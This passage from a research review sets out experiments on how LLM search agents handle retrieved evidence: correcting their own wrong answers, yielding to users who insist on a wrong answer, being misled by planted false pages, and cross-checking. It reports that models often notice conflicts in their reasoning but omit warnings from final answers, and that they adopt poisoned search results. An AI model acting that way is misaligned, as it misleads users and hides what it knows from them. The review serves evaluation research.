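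Researchers asked four open-weight models BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book and kept the questions that each model got wrong. They then asked those questions again, without a search tool but with passages that included the right answer. In one condition, the conversation contained the model's earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence. In another, the user claimed to be certain of that wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

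| Model | No earlier answer | Model's own wrong answer | User insists on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Nemotron | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

Three of the models corrected their own mistakes almost every time once they had the evidence. Nemotron lost 16.1 points when its own wrong answer was in the conversation and 32.9 points when the user insisted, usually because it repeated the mistake.

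gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, but for a different reason. Among the 67 questions it no longer got right, it abstained on 34 and repeated the wrong answer on only 19. The request to confirm may partly explain this, since a model that finds no support for a claim may say so and stop there.

The researchers then tested Qwen3.5 on 25 questions and Nemotron on 26, giving each model a search tool and up to 20 rounds. In some runs, they put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results. In others, they put either the decisive passage or, for comparison, an unhelpful one directly into the context.

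| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Ordinary search | A page with the answer appeared in the results in 31–44% of runs |
| Reading | That page placed first in the results | The agent opened a decisive source in 36–46% of runs |
| Revising | Answer in the context, no search tool | A confident wrong answer cost Nemotron 16.1 points and the other models 2.0 or less |
| Finishing | Decisive passage in the context, search tool available | Nemotron returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs |

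Replacing the unhelpful passage with the decisive one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Qwen3.5 answered 44 of 50 questions correctly with the decisive passage, so much of its difficulty came before it received the evidence.

With a search tool, Nemotron answered only 21 of 51 questions correctly, compared with 89% from the same passages without one. It often kept searching for information it already had until it reached the limit, then produced no text even when the harness asked for a final answer. The scorer also rejected answers in bold type, and accepting them would have raised the total to 25.

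These samples are small, but they agree with a larger test. In about three-quarters of the runs where Liu and Zhu had Kimi K2.6 search and it answered incorrectly (excluding runs with no answer), its searches had returned a document with the correct answer. A better retriever would not have fixed those errors. Similarly, when Pagadala and colleagues returned 20 results per search instead of five, the share of documents with the answer that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

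### When stored knowledge and documents disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A document may contradict the model's stored knowledge, two documents may contradict each other, or the model may have stored inconsistent versions of a fact, as when it gives different answers to two wordings of the same question.

When search results contradict what a model knows, the model usually follows the results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, changed the answers in real search results to plausible false ones. The 14 models tested gave the false answer 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Newer models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still gave the false answer about half the time, and 33–40% of the time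 when they had answered correctly without searching.

Following the results is often sensible, because a model's training data can't show whether a football club has changed coaches since training ended. But some models also followed altered results about facts that cannot change. All 14 could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after reading them. The models repeated absurd answers less often. When the results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" as the German chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

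Models often identify the conflict in their reasoning but don't mention it in their final answers. Qwen3-235B's reasoning referred to a conflict in 59% of the runs in which it adopted a false search result. But across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the final answers containing false information included a warning to the user.

Models can also rely on stored knowledge when they shouldn't. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse at following a document that contradicted what they knew, even when the task required them to rely on the document. This matters for a company whose manual differs from common practice.

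Researchers disagree about which facts are easiest to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were less persuasive about facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicted a model's resistance better than the fact's popularity did. Yang and colleagues, however, found that models adopted false answers more often for fast-changing facts. The difference may arise because models often lack the current answer.

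Stored knowledge helps a model choose between documents that disagree. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested conflicts across languages and found that models chose best when their stored knowledge was right in both languages and worst when it was wrong in both. Models are therefore least able to judge sources on questions they would get wrong from memory, which is where they most need those sources.

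Some conflicts between search results have no single correct answer. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions likely to produce conflicting search results and had experts label the differences. In 115 cases, the sources held opposing opinions or reported contradictory research, and a model should describe the disagreement. In another 115, they gave different but compatible answers, which a model should combine. For example, whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city.

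### False, outdated and planted pages

Outdated pages seem to be a much more common problem than false ones. Among the 458 questions that Cattan and colleagues collected, 62 had conflicts caused by outdated information and only five had misinformation. They chose questions that were prone to conflict, so these are not rates for ordinary searches. Search engines may also fail to filter out pages planted to mislead. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a test on 100 research tasks, adding one false document to the collection lowered the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 points, although all the true records were still there. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports a similar drop for six frontier models when a false article came first in the results. The models could have looked for other sources, but they did little extra searching.

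### How exposed each design is

A fixed pipeline that searches only approved documents will rarely retrieve a page planted to mislead it, though it may still return last year's policy. An agent on the open web reads more pages, so it is more likely to find false ones. If one page in 100 is false, a single search that returns ten pages has about a 10% chance of including at least one false page, while twenty searches that return 100 different pages in total have a 63% chance. The agent also finds more true pages, so the accuracy of its answer depends on whether it compares the pages it finds.

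Once a model receives false text, it matters little whether the text came from fixed retrieval or model-driven search. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false search content in different ways. The models adopted it 75.4% of the time when it came from a search tool and 82.7% when it was in the prompt as context, as in fixed retrieval.

In *DRNOISE*, with the false document in the collection, GPT-5.4 got 12 of 100 tasks right when it searched, and 91 when the prompt contained all the true records along with the false document. GPT-5.4 could therefore usually work out the truth when it had all the records. But the gap probably overstates the advantage of supplying documents in advance, because the test used oracle retrieval. A real pipeline would have to find those records with one search, and the tests on multi-hop questions suggest that it would miss many of them.

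The agent did worse partly because it stopped searching sooner. The false document reduced its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. The agent found at least one true record in every task, but it found all the records needed for the answer in only 16% of tasks, compared with 45% without the false document.

The order of results also affects agents more than models given all the evidence in the prompt. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional collections in which some documents supported a wrong answer. Placing a wrong document above a right one at the top of the search results raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 points in nine of ten models. When the prompt contained all the evidence, the order hardly mattered, except for one model. The comparison is uneven because the agents had only three tool calls, while the prompt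 with all the evidence included three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one.

An agent can also search in a way that favours its first guess. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Six of nine models lost between 15 and 44 points of accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost none. GPT-5.6 Luna became 55.5 points less likely to find any document that contradicted the suggestion. Qwen3-Next usually found such documents but opened them less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them but still followed the user in 45% of those cases.

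Luna's result may depend heavily on the search tool, which matched keywords, so a query that includes the suggested name will return documents containing it. On the more realistic BrowseComp-Plus collection, with an embedding retriever, Pagadala and colleagues saw much less distortion. A wrong guess made Qwen3.5 mention that guess in more queries, but the pages it found differed from those of an ordinary run no more than the pages from two ordinary runs differed from each other.

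### What cross-checking gains

A fixed pipeline can't fetch a second source, but it can compare the documents with the model's stored knowledge. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,250 questions with altered passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly with standard fixed retrieval and 44.7% without retrieval, so the altered passages must still have contained useful information. In a harsher test, where the passages stated common misconceptions as fact, standard retrieval got only 15.0% right.

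The method has the model write down the answer the documents imply and its own answer, find the claim on which the two differ, and then decide. This raised accuracy on the altered passages to 78.1%. A simpler instruction, to override the context when it conflicts with established facts, achieved most of that gain, with 73.5% accuracy. Neither method can help much when the model doesn't know the fact.

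An agent can look for independent evidence, but general instructions to do so have had modest effects. In *DRNOISE*, telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it retrieved raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to 67, but those instructions were written with this kind of false document in mind, and an agent on the open web wouldn't know what kind to look for.

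When Yang and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results with further tool use, the share of false answers fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%, and accuracy when the results were correct stayed at 94.2%. The instruction was unlikely to help much because further searches returned the same false answer. Telling models to compare the results with their own knowledge reduced the share of false answers more, to 67.6%, but accuracy when the results were correct fell to 90.9%.

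The effect also varies widely between models. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer, accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 opened hardly any more opposing documents, so it must have gained mainly by weighing them better. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.
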